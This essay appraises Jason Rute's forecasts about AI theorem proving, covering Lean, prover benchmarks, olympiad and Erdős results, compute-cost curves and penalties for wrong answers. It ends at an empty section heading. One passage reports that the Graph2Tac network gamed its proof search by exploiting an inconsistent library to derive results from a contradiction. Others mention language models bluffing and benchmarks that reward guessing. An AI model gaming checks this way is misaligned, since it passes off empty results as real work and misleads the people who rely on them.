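# Jason Rute on how fast AI is getting better at mathematics

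## Who Jason Rute is and what he comments on

Jason Rute is a former mathematician who builds AI systems that prove theorems. Since 2019 he has also commented publicly on the field, mostly on the discussion forum for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He is worth reading on how soon AI will prove theorems mathematicians care about, and on how anyone will know the proofs are right.

In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an AI agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean because language models still make mistakes when they reason in ordinary prose. *Proving Theorems with Lean and Machine Learning*, the abstract of a tutorial at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, warns that an error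 can sit deep inside an AI-written argument and that checking by hand takes a lot of time and expertise.

### From randomness to theorem provers

In his CV, Rute lists a first degree in mechanical engineering, mathematics and philosophy, and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, finished in 2013 under the logician Jeremy Avigad. He worked on computability (which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve) and on algorithmic randomness, which uses computability to define what makes a single infinite sequence random. Before graduate school he had spent some time on Flyspeck, the project in which Thomas Hales and others produced a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack equal balls, and he is one of 22 authors on the resulting 2017 paper. After four years of research and teaching at Penn State he left academia, and in 2018 he became lead data scientist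 at CIBO Technologies, where he worked on crop models. He moved to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in November 2021 to do AI research, and by September 2025 he was at the French AI company Mistral AI.

Rute (2019) introduced himself to the Lean forum in May of that year, in *AI and theorem proving*. He said that he had lost interest in theorem proving after Flyspeck and had recently regained it, and he added a disclaimer: "I am only an interested outsider." That soon stopped being true. Eight months later Rute (2020), in *ML for Lean*, asked the forum how to connect machine learning to Lean, and he had already started a document on what one such connection would require. The following January Rute (2021), in *Lean Together 2021 ML talks*, announced his own talk on a dataset and training environment for Lean. He did all this while working at the crop-modelling company.

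Rute has a professional stake in the field as well as expertise. Jiang (2025), in *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI*, named him as a member of a new team that planned to build a single model combining a prover, a proof agent and an autoformalizer, which translates ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check. The company has since released a model for writing Lean proofs, which it describes in Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*. This stake is relevant to Rute's argument that the world needs better autoformalization. But he made that argument on the social network Bluesky in December 2024, when he was still at IBM and some nine months before Mistral advertised the team, so it's hard to attribute his opinion to the Mistral job. IBM was paying him to work on related problems, however, so he was hardly neutral then either.

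### A very small theorem in Lean

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. The program it runs is called a proof assistant. People write mathematics in the program's exact language, and it verifies every step. Most AI work on mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean. An informal proof is the ordinary kind, written in prose and symbols, which other mathematicians read and judge.

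Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line is the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Everything after `by` is the proof, written as commands called tactics. In an informal proof, most people would write "obvious" here. The closest equivalent in Lean is the tactic `rfl`, which proves an equation whose two sides are equal by definition. `rfl` alone fails here because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 = n is true by definition but 0 + n = n needs an argument.

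The proof uses the `induction` tactic, which replaces the goal with two smaller ones. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which `rfl` proves. The second is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, where we can assume that 0 + k = k. This assumption is named `ih`, for induction hypothesis. The `rw` tactic rewrites the left side as (0 + k) + 1, then uses `ih` to turn 0 + k into k. Both sides are now k + 1, so no goals remain and the theorem is proved.

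Each tactic in Lean is a small program that builds part of a low-level object called the proof term. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished term, so nobody has to trust the tactics or whoever suggested them. This makes Lean attractive for AI, because a language model can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful, provided that the kernel catches the errors.

Real proofs draw on mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, rather than starting from facts as basic as 0 + n = n. Mathlib already held more than 46,000 results in 2021. A formalizer who needs a standard fact looks it up there and cites it, as the small proof above cites `Nat.add_assoc`.

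The kernel can't check whether the statement on the first line is the one the mathematician had in mind. Subtraction is a well-known source of mistakes. On Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so a formula that looks like a familiar identity may mean something else, and may even be false. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one behind it is called a misformalization. People make such mistakes when they translate by hand. Machines can make them too in autoformalization, where they translate statements, definitions or whole proofs, and there may be nobody who reads the result closely.

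### The two provers he helped to build

*Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for Lean in which a language model receives the current goal as text and returns a list of candidate tactics, each with a score. For the theorem above, the list might include `rfl` and `induction n`. Lean runs every candidate. The program discards tactics that raise an error (here `rfl`) and adds the new partial proofs from tactics that make progress to a queue. It then takes the most promising partial proof from the queue and queries the model again. It stops when a partial proof has no goals left, the queue is empty, or it has used up its budget, which in the tests was 512 rounds or ten minutes per theorem.

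Rute had described the same picture two years earlier in his first long forum post, with a tree whose nodes are partial proofs, branches for the possible next steps, and a neural network to guide the search. The models are now much larger, and many write a whole proof at once instead of one tactic at a time, but they still propose steps or proofs for a checker to accept or reject. Chaudhuri reports that even a basic agent that alternated between writing Lean and having Lean check it could reproduce the successes on the Erdős problems, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

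The 2021 paper addressed a shortage of training data, since humans had written too few tactic proofs to train a large model well. Every finished proof also produces a low-level proof term, and Han and colleagues turned those terms into extra exercises, such as guessing the next lemma or filling in a missing piece of a proof. With the exercises, the system proved 48% of 3,071 held-out mathlib theorems, up from 32%. Lean's version of `rfl` alone proved 1.1%. On a harder test of 2,807 theorems added to mathlib after the team collected its data, the system proved 37%. That figure is probably a better guide to how useful the tool was, because new theorems often involve definitions absent from the training data, though it is inflated by the roughly 12% of new theorems that were so trivial that `rfl` was enough.

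The other paper, *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024), deals with new definitions. Rute was one of its three equal lead contributors. It presents a neural network for Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq. The network computes a representation of an unfamiliar definition from the definition's structure, so it can use concepts absent from its training data. On theorems from packages the network had never seen, this raised the share proved from 17.4% to 26.1%. A much simpler program, which looks up similar situations in recent proofs and copies the tactics, proved 25.8% by itself. Together the two proved 33.2%, so they evidently succeed on rather different theorems.

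*Graph2Tac* leaves a package called tlc out of its comparisons because the network had exploited an inconsistency there. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, and a proof assistant will accept the result because each step is valid given the previous ones. Nobody had set out to build a system that cheats, but the search rewarded finished proofs, and the contradiction was the shortest way to one. A formal proof therefore guarantees a result only relative to its assumptions, and Rute had seen a fairly small model exploit inconsistent ones.

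The test theorems in both papers came from existing libraries, so a human had already proved each of them, and neither paper shows AI doing new mathematics. Many of the theorems are minor lemmas that a formalizer would gladly hand over. The papers do show that Rute knows firsthand how people build these systems, how they choose the benchmarks, and how a percentage can mislead. Other people built most of the systems he comments on, and he relies on announcements and papers for those, as everyone else does, though he is better prepared than most to read them.

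### What there is to read

Most of Rute's commentary is on Zulip, the chat platform the Lean community uses for discussion. He has also written short posts on Bluesky and given several recorded talks, including *Deep learning in interactive theorem proving* (Rute, 2023) at a mathematics institute at UCLA. His Zulip posts range from one-line replies to essays of a thousand words or more, and other people in the discussions replied to him. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and an early champion of Lean, joined the first thread within minutes, and Christian Szegedy, who then led Google's work on AI and theorem proving, joined it a few months later.

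This is conversation, and it would be a mistake to score it as formal forecasting. In the May 2019 thread he wrote that automatic theorem proving would have to learn to build its own tactics or lemmas to scale. Nine minutes later he remembered that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had succeeded without a comparable ingredient that its makers had thought essential, and he added that lemmas might matter less than he thought. He presumably held both views loosely. A claim that he repeats over several years with reasons deserves much more weight than a passing remark like these.

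Rute attaches warnings to his own opinions. His Bluesky post on autoformalization opens with "Hot take". In *The Last Mile* (Rute, 2025), a January talk on why AI provers had not become everyday tools, he told the audience that he was being deliberately provocative, that the opinions were his own and not his employer's, and that he could be wrong about both the problems and the solutions. He also called himself one of the worst offenders. When he opened a forum thread for reactions to the talk, the mathematician Terence Tao replied that the bottlenecks he had described were really important, so his criticisms seem to have been roughly right.

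The record is also uneven over time. In *Parting gift of my notes*, posted the month he joined IBM, Rute (2021) told the forum that he would be posting less, and perhaps less freely, and shared a set of notes he called rough. His silence on a topic after that is weak evidence about what he thought of it.

In a copy of his Bluesky posts archived in November 2025, Rute's latest dated post is from 16 July of that year. In it he asks which Lean versions of the problems people would use when they ran their AI systems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The latest text by him that a search found is an undated recruiting notice for Mistral AI on the Rocq forum, which matches almost word for word the notice that Jiang posted on the Lean forum on 29 September 2025. The search found no post by Rute from 2026, but it was not exhaustive and may well have missed something he wrote. He spoke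 at the Lean community's annual meeting in 2021 and 2025, but the Zulip Chat Archive's *Lean Together 2026* (2026) lists about forty discussion threads from the next meeting, none about a talk by him. The views in the following sections therefore date from September 2025 at the latest, eight months before Chaudhuri's paper on the Erdős problems appeared.

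## What he expected AI to prove, and when

Rute thought that AI would solve olympiad problems and modest open problems, but he doubted that the systems of his day would solve famous conjectures. An olympiad problem already has a solution, and a strong school student can find one in an hour or two. A modest open problem has no known solution, often because few people have looked for one. A famous conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis about how the prime numbers are spread out, is one that many excellent mathematicians have tried and failed to prove. By the end of November 2026, AI had solved problems of all three kinds.

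He rarely gave dates. Most of his predictions are orderings (this will come before that) or a "maybe soon".

### The outlook in 2019

In his first long forum post, in May 2019, Rute predicted that "in the end neural networks will win" in theorem proving. Many of the best theorem-proving programs of the time avoided neural networks because they were too slow, and relied on features that people had designed by hand. Rute argued that a network slows down each step of a search by a roughly constant factor, but the number of branches it saves grows exponentially. For a ten-step proof, there are about ten trillion sequences to try with 20 plausible tactics at each step, and about ten million with 5. A network that narrows 20 options to 5 is therefore worth using even if it runs a thousand times slower, and its advantage grows as proofs get longer.

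Rute's bet proved right. In the same post he explained why AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind used to master chess and Go, suited theorem proving. Five years later Google DeepMind (2024) described its Lean prover AlphaProof as a language model coupled with AlphaZero. Rute wasn't the only one to see this, and he said that several groups were already trying similar searches.

He also thought practical aids, such as tactics that fill in the obvious parts of a proof, would likely come before AI could solve olympiad problems, automatically translate the research literature, develop new areas of mathematics or solve really hard research problems. This prediction has held up less well. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level in July 2024, and six months later Rute gave his talk on why AI provers had not become everyday tools. The aids existed by then (he had helped to build one), but few people relied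 on them.

After Kevin Buzzard replied that making definitions is an art, like making new tools, Rute agreed that discovering definitions and "interesting" results would be among the last things anyone figured out how to do well.

### Whether pattern recognition can produce a definition

That October Rute summarised a manifesto by Christian Szegedy, who wanted to train a theorem prover and an autoformalizer together. Tim Daly, who had written a rule-based reasoning language that IBM used, objected. He argued that deep learning recognizes patterns, so it might learn new tactics from many proofs. But some problems that are easy to state still seem to need whole new areas of mathematics, which begin with definitions, and Daly asked what a tactic for constructing a definition would look like. He later added that a network that generates realistic faces is trained on millions of faces, but there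 aren't millions of similar definitions to learn from.

Szegedy answered that a good definition compresses mathematics by shortening existing proofs or turning known statements into special cases. A system could therefore generate candidate definitions and keep the ones that compress best. This at least provides a criterion for choosing definitions, though it seems better suited to simplifying known mathematics than to starting a new subject.

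Rute answered with an analogy to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's makers had made progress largely by combining tools from other areas, such as language processing, and he expected the same to happen in mathematics. He accepted as valid a pessimist's concerns that AlphaStar only matched patterns, that it owed its wins to speed and many lifetimes of practice, and that good humans still beat it. He wanted to see how far the existing techniques would go before anyone gave up because they had no plan for definitions. He thought the field was on the right track "even if there is still decades of research needed".

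When Daly repeated that theorem proving is not pattern recognition, Rute conceded that definitions and lemmas were the most significant challenge, that pattern recognition alone would not produce deep definitions, and that Szegedy's lab might not have thought the problem through. But he maintained that intuition is a kind of pattern recognition and surely helps people find definitions, and that deep learning also includes methods for exploring, planning and asking what-if questions. Daly called these terms anthropomorphic labels, "just words", and Rute went back and added links to papers for them.

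The dispute was over whether anyone needs to know how a machine could invent definitions before expecting it to do serious mathematics. Rute's side has been right about proofs, since AI went on to prove a great deal while the question about definitions stayed open. There is less evidence about definitions themselves. *AIProver* (2026) cites an expert review of formal mathematics written by Anthropic's model Claude, which found the model strong at repairing proofs and poor at definitions. That fits only loosely with what Rute and Buzzard said in 2019, because writing a known definition well in Lean is a different skill from inventing a new one.

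It isn't clear what Rute expected to take "decades." If he meant proving famous conjectures, his estimate was far too long, because AI did it in seven years. If he meant developing deep new concepts by itself, it is too early to tell after seven years whether he was right.

### Olympiad problems

The IMO Grand Challenge was to build an AI that could write formal proofs good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. In January 2023, Rute called it "more of an idea than a concrete plan" in a long-running forum thread, *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020). He suspected that nothing would happen until some group had an AI that it thought could do well. Buzzard, who sat on the committee, confirmed that the challenge was inactive.

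Rute had been 99% sure that the first computer solutions to the challenge would be formal, but after Minerva, a Google language model that solved mathematics problems in ordinary prose, he was 80% sure. Johan Commelin, another Lean user, replied that ChatGPT was so good at bluffing that it had strengthened his view that he would believe a computer's proof only if it was formally verified. Rute thought the open question was whether bluffing is a fundamental property of language models or something people could fix.

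Daniel Selsam, who had created the challenge, went further and called formal proof "the underdog". He argued that prose models would improve as a side effect of companies building bigger models, while the formal route needed a lot of hard human work that few people had an incentive to do.

The first strong result was a formal one, when AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry earned a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 problems. The first gold-medal scores came a year later from OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), competed in natural language. Rute's 80% looks better if silver counts as a solution than if only gold does. One event can't refute a probability, but he was right to lower it, and Selsam was closer on the gold.

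Rute did not foresee how soon AI would reach silver-medal level at the olympiad. In July 2023 someone reported that ChatGPT had produced nonsense on the first problem of that year's olympiad, and Rute wasn't sure that any existing system would do much better. In August he knew of nobody publicly preparing for the 2024 contest, though he sensibly added that he'd be surprised if anyone admitted to it.

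That November a trading firm announced a $10 million prize fund for an AI that could win gold with solutions in prose. The fund also rewarded partial progress, and entrants had to make their models public. In *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (Renshaw, 2023), Rute imagined a technology company winning gold and publishing in *Nature*, but not qualifying for the prize because its system was proprietary. Other teams would then rush to reproduce the result publicly. The gold medals of 2025 did go to closed models. Rute also worried that so much money would stop teams from sharing partial results, and Buzzard replied that people from DeepMind had told him this was already happening. Rute still thought formal proof could be an important part of the winning system, even if the final answer had to be in prose.

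### Modest open problems

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) that scored surprisingly high on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. In *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...* (Eric, 2024), Rute said he was impressed. He wondered whether enough computing would let AI solve easier unsolved problems, like those a graduate student solves for a first paper. "Maybe soon?" he wrote, and asked people who knew the benchmark better for their thoughts. Three days later he suggested starting with questions left open in recent papers or on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians post questions.

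Buzzard was more definite the following May. In *Current state of AI for Mathematics and what could come n...* (Nguyễn, 2025), a newcomer asked what was keeping AI from doing research mathematics. Buzzard answered that mathematics is hard and AI is poor at rigorous reasoning. He said that a model trains on known ideas and so can find proofs that use them, but he saw no way for it to reach new ideas. He thought it ridiculous "right now" to suppose that computers could do interesting new mathematics autonomously, and said systems that reliably prove theorems on their own were "a year or two at least" away.

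Rute replied that it depended on the problem. Unsolved mathematics varies enormously, and AI only had to find a niche in it. It might search the literature for ideas, work through something tedious from start to finish, come up with ideas in a slightly non-human way, or get lucky, "as many humans do". He thought the field was just getting started on "certain theorems that humans can't solve".

Andy Jiang (a different person from the Jiang who posted Mistral's job notice) was bolder than either. He thought that a data center full of AI chips already had more raw ability than any human, that only better training methods were needed, and that one to two years to surpass human performance seemed reasonable. He noted that his dates were close to Buzzard's, but the two disagreed about whether anything fundamental was missing. Justin Asher, who joined the same discussion, gave no date. He thought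 the biggest obstacle was that nobody could define what makes a problem worth pursuing, and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could succeed once somebody did.

The first clear case came about a year after Rute's "maybe soon". *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had proved one version of an Erdős problem. It wasn't clear that Erdős had intended this version, so a further run, building on a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, produced a second formal proof two days later. Nobody found an earlier solution in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods. Another Erdős problem that AI solved that month, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection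 test, so olympiad problems and modest open problems are less distinct than they sound.

Single successes don't show how often AI fails. Chaudhuri reported the first large test in May 2026. Besides the 353 Erdős problems, the agent tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences, and proved 44. Two of the Erdős questions the agent settled had been open since 1970, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) then gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems that its makers had picked in advance for interest and difficulty.

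| Test | Problems | Solved | Reported cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 (2.5%) | a few hundred dollars |
| Chaudhuri, May 2026 | 492 OEIS conjectures | 44 (9%) | about $10 |
| Adamczewski, August 2026 | the same 492 | 147 (30%), best model | about $10 |
| *FrontierMath Erdős*, September 2026 | 68 harder Erdős problems | 2 (3%), best model | about $10,000 |

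The costs are not directly comparable because only the $10,000 includes failed attempts. In the May test, the agent failed on about 38 Erdős problems for each one it solved, so if a failure cost about as much as a success, the total cost per solved problem was also roughly $10,000. For Adamczewski's best model, counting every failure at the $50 limit would raise the cost from $10 to at most about $130.

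The OEIS conjectures are also fairly easy targets. A language model chose them, with instructions to leave out famous problems. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and the database lists no links or references on the underlying sequence for nearly half. Many of those that were resolved may have still been open because nobody had tried them.

Other evidence is closer to the graduate-student level Rute described. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that extracts open questions from research papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science and tries to answer them, which is almost exactly what he had suggested in December 2024. It found a few hundred solutions, and some of the papers' authors plan to include them in revised versions. Aarhus University also reports that in June 2026 about thirty referees blindly graded AI answers to ten unpublished research-level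 problems, and that the best of four systems solved six. Rute's "maybe soon" is too vague to deserve much credit as a forecast, but AI did reach this level within about eighteen months.

Buzzard's "a year or two at least" also still stands, because a system that solves 3% or 30% of a list does not prove things reliably. His argument that models only look through training data has held up less well. The 2019 argument about general tools has held up better, because Adamczewski's simple setup solved more than three times as many OEIS conjectures as the elaborate purpose-built agent. Some of that gap may come from the models, since the best one in the simple setup was about three months newer than the agent's.

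### Famous conjectures

The day after his "maybe soon", Rute asked how much people would pay (a million dollars, a billion, a trillion) if somebody had an algorithm that they believed would scale up to solving the Riemann hypothesis. He didn't think AlphaProof or o3 was that algorithm. He expected both to plateau on problems of that type, meaning that more computing would stop helping beyond some point. He added that the upper limit is hard to measure.

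Alex Meiburg, another forum member, took the question about money seriously. He thought a million dollars would be a bargain for the ideas in such a proof, but a trillion would be too much, since it roughly equals four years of salaries for every professor and graduate student in the United States. Rute replied that people should look for AI that makes partial progress across a range of related problems, so they could see what each dollar was buying and decide whether to keep spending. He hoped nobody was serious about rushing to the Riemann hypothesis before trying much simpler problems. In May 2025 he was still skeptical that AI would prove it, but he said he'd be equally skeptical of any given human, even Terence Tao.

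On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers. In September, OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

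This doesn't refute what Rute wrote in December 2024, because his claim was about AlphaProof and o3, and a much later model proved the theorem. Nobody is known to have spent a billion dollars running either system on the Riemann hypothesis, so his claim about a plateau remains untested. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

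This defence may be too generous to Rute. Most people who read his posts at the time would have concluded that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a long way off, but it came 23 months later. Many others held the same view. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether such a proof was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). The same month a forum member calling himself Mr Proof (2025), in *Maths in 5 years time*, predicted that AI would solve two or three of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Another member understandably thought the post read like a parody, since it ended with a ban on human mathematicians, but sixteen months later AI had solved two of the problems.

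### Whether he was a skeptic who changed his mind

In May 2019, when neural networks were still doing worse than simpler methods at theorem proving, Rute called himself "very hopeful". He later shortened his timeline from "decades of research" to "maybe soon", after watching AlphaProof and o3 turn large amounts of computing into results. He also became less sure that formal proof would succeed at the olympiad first. He still believed that general methods would carry over to mathematics, and he was still reluctant to bet on AI proving the famous conjectures.

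He also kept arguing the same way. Daly in 2019 and Buzzard in 2025 both told him that a machine trained on existing mathematics could not produce the new ideas that hard problems need. Both times Rute largely agreed about the hardest problems but replied that a lot of useful mathematics was easier than that. This made him a good guide to modest open problems, but it also meant that he never said when the hardest ones might be solved. Two of them were solved within eighteen months of his exchange with Buzzard.

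## How he judges a reported advance

When a company reports that its AI has reached a new level in mathematics, Rute tends to ask how much computing the system used, how hard the problems were, how often it was wrong, and whether anyone else can use it. He raised these questions separately, in forum replies and short posts, mostly between July 2024 and June 2025.

### How much computing it took

*IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced AlphaProof on the Lean forum on 25 July 2024, and Rute posted his first reactions the next morning. He was struck by how ordinary the design looked. It combined autoformalized practice problems, proof search and reinforcement learning, which he called "the standard pipeline". He concluded that "massive compute and a massive team" could achieve a lot, and hoped the result would inspire new ideas and not just a desire for more computing.

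According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on the results for weeks. People translated the contest problems by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Kevin Buzzard asked, with a smiley, whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Google DeepMind didn't say how much hardware it used, so the three days are a poor measure of the amount of computing.

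Rute couldn't tell what the system was doing for all that time. It might have been searching one giant tree of partial proofs, searching many trees, or training further on the single problem. He wondered whether "AlphaZero" was just branding, and hoped it was, because that would mean the system used new ideas. In October he watched a talk by David Silver, who had advised the project, and summarized it. A language model wrote many variants of the contest problem, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the attempts. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini model proposed candidates. Rute concluded that the novel parts all came from language models, but that the system still relied mainly on AlphaZero-style search and training. The full paper came out in November 2025, and a passage quoted in Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*,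 confirms that Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers.

This kind of reading is useful for forecasting. Nobody else can repeat a result that comes from a secret idea until the idea gets out, but if the result comes mostly from a known method used at great scale, other groups can repeat it once they have the money or the price falls.

Rute read o3 in much the same way. On 20 December 2024, in Eric's forum thread about FrontierMath, he wrote "Scaling laws are real", and ten minutes later he added that o3 was probably costing thousands of dollars per problem. He was guessing from what he had heard about o3's best scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. He asked for a reference, but nobody in the thread supplied one. Mario Carneiro, a longtime Lean developer, said he had already found one cent per problem a bit iffy for a tool meant to help people formalize mathematics.

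The next day another AI researcher, Albert Jiang, hoped that an olympiad question would cost less than a dollar within a year. Rute had "no doubt" that the price would fall a long way. He had learned that OpenAI was running o3 many times on each problem and taking a majority vote, which he considered one of the least efficient ways to search. He expected better models to need fewer samples.

### The plot and the single number

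When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, its makers reported that the best models solved less than 2% of it. Six weeks later OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. Auguste Poiroux, another forum member, objected that the models had been tested under very different limits. The earlier models had one attempt per problem and at most 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), although OpenAI advised users to reserve at least 25,000 for its reasoning models. He suspected that the contrast was partly marketing, though he also thought o3 was real progress.

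Poiroux had made the point about the token limit in November, before o3, and Rute had agreed that such limits were "arbitrary and harmful". Rute also understood that the benchmark's makers were stuck, because they couldn't afford to run the best systems at full strength and didn't want to give the problems to companies that could. In December he said people should stop describing any benchmark as solved or not solved, because the score depends on how much computing is used, and "we should look at the plot, not a single number".

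In an invented example, two systems take the same test, and both show log-linear scaling. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 8 points to System A's score and 13 to System B's.

| Spending per problem (invented) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | 4% |
| $10 | 18% | 17% |
| $100 | 26% | 30% |
| $1,000 | 34% | 43% |

If A's makers report its score at $1 per problem and B's makers report its score at $1,000, the headline comparison is 10% against 43%, and B looks four times as good. But the two are about equal at $10, and A is clearly better at $1. The plot also suggests that B would need $10,000 per problem to reach 56%, though the line may not stay straight that far.

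Mistral AI has since published a real curve of this kind. In July 2026 it released Leanstral 1.5, a model for writing Lean proofs. Rute's team at Mistral had planned to build something similar, but the company signed the announcement "Leanstral Team" without naming anyone, so it is unknown whether he worked on the model. Mistral tested it on 672 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, with eight attempts at each. The company reports that the model solved 44 with a budget of 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million and 587 with four million.

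In percentages, these figures rise by about 50 points per tenfold increase in tokens up to a million, which is close to a straight line, and then by about 23 points. Some flattening is inevitable, since only a quarter of the problems remained by then and they were presumably the hardest. Someone who saw only "587 of 672" would not know that the same model scores 7% on a small token budget.

A plot of score against cost can mislead if it stops too early, as Mistral AI's results for the first Leanstral show. In March 2026 Mistral reported that the model's score on a test of real formalization work rose from 21.9 to 26.3 to 29.3 as the cost doubled from $18 to $36 to $72, and described this as linear scaling. The next two doublings added only 1.7 and 0.9 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 for $1,650. Leanstral was far cheaper, but it would probably never have reached that score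 with more attempts.

Mistral says Leanstral 1.5 costs about $4 per Putnam problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for a rival that solved seven fewer. The "thousands of dollars" figure for o3 was for different problems, so the comparison is loose, but Rute seems to have been right that the cost would fall steeply.

### How hard the problems were

Rute began asking questions about FrontierMath within 15 minutes of its appearance on the forum. He wanted to know whether the problems were in ordinary language, how many there were, whether they were public, and how sure the makers were that their answers were correct. He also asked who Epoch AI was, why it had built the benchmark, and who would maintain it. He still had in mind miniF2F, an older set of formal problems that split into several versions after its creators left OpenAI.

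Rute at first missed how much the problems varied in difficulty. The publicity included remarks by Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers about how hard the problems were. On 21 December, the day after saying he was impressed by o3, Rute reported that those remarks applied only to the hardest of three tiers. About a quarter of the problems were in the lowest tier. These were roughly at olympiad level but required only a numerical answer, while olympiad problems require a proof.

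A score of 25% could in principle come entirely from the easiest quarter of the problems. That probably isn't what happened, but the score alone can't rule it out, and a reader who had seen only Tao's and Gowers's remarks would have imagined a much more impressive result. Olympiad results are easier to interpret because people take the same test. Only five of 609 contestants solved the hardest problem that AlphaProof solved.

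Whether a model gives an answer or a proof also matters. Buzzard argued in the May 2025 thread that a model that gets the right number might just have become a good guesser, and that it is very hard to write a question whose answer shows the reasoning was sound. Epoch AI has acknowledged that real-world tasks rarely have short right-or-wrong answers, and wants benchmarks to include work that is harder to grade.

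Rute applied the same scrutiny to the press. In June 2025 someone posted a *Scientific American* article in the forum thread started by Nguyễn, about a secret meeting where mathematicians had tried to outsmart o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Rute replied four minutes later that the article was a bit confusing. He thought it gave the impression that the AI had solved an open problem, "which I don't think it did", and he linked to a more balanced account by someone who had been there. He hedged this correction and relied on that person's account. Nine days earlier, in the same thread, he had defended the idea that AI would soon prove some theorems that humans can't, so he was not skeptical of every strong claim about AI.

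### How often the system was wrong

On the day he asked for plots, Rute also proposed on Bluesky that all benchmarks should "severely punish" wrong answers and neither reward nor punish blank ones. He reasoned that AI is most useful when we know an answer is correct. He did not specify in his opening post how large the penalty should be.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 problems, with one point for each right answer. Model A answers every problem, and Model B leaves half of them blank.

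| (invented) | Right | Wrong | Blank | No penalty | Lose 1 per error | Lose 4 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| Model B | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 40 |

The usual scoring puts A ahead, but deducting more than about a third of a point per wrong answer puts B ahead. For a mathematician who has to check the answers by hand, B is probably the better tool, because 48 of its 50 answers are right. A solves 12 more problems, but 40 of its 100 answers are wrong, and they aren't marked.

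Such scoring also changes when an unsure model should answer. With a penalty of *p* points, a model that has probability *q* of being right gains *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average by answering, so it should answer only when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). For a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 80%.

But this discourages long shots, and research consists largely of long shots. A model with a 10% chance on each of 100 open problems would solve about ten of them, which would be wonderful, but with a 4-point penalty for each wrong answer its expected score is −350, so it would do better to leave them all blank. In November 2024, when every model solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, severe penalties could have pushed any model that kept guessing far below zero, and the best strategy would have been to answer nothing. The scoring also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key, which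 Rute had asked about. When the key marks a correct answer as wrong, the model's score ends up five points lower than it should be, instead of one.

These objections have much less force where Lean checks the work. When an agent fails on an Erdős problem, Lean rejects its proof, which has the same effect as giving no answer. Rute's proposal therefore makes the most sense for systems that answer in prose, with a penalty that depends on how hard an error is to catch. Less than nine months later, OpenAI published a paper that attributed language models' false statements partly to tests that reward guessing. In it, OpenAI also called for benchmarks to penalize wrong guesses, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Lack of Guessing Penalties*.

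### Whether anyone can use it

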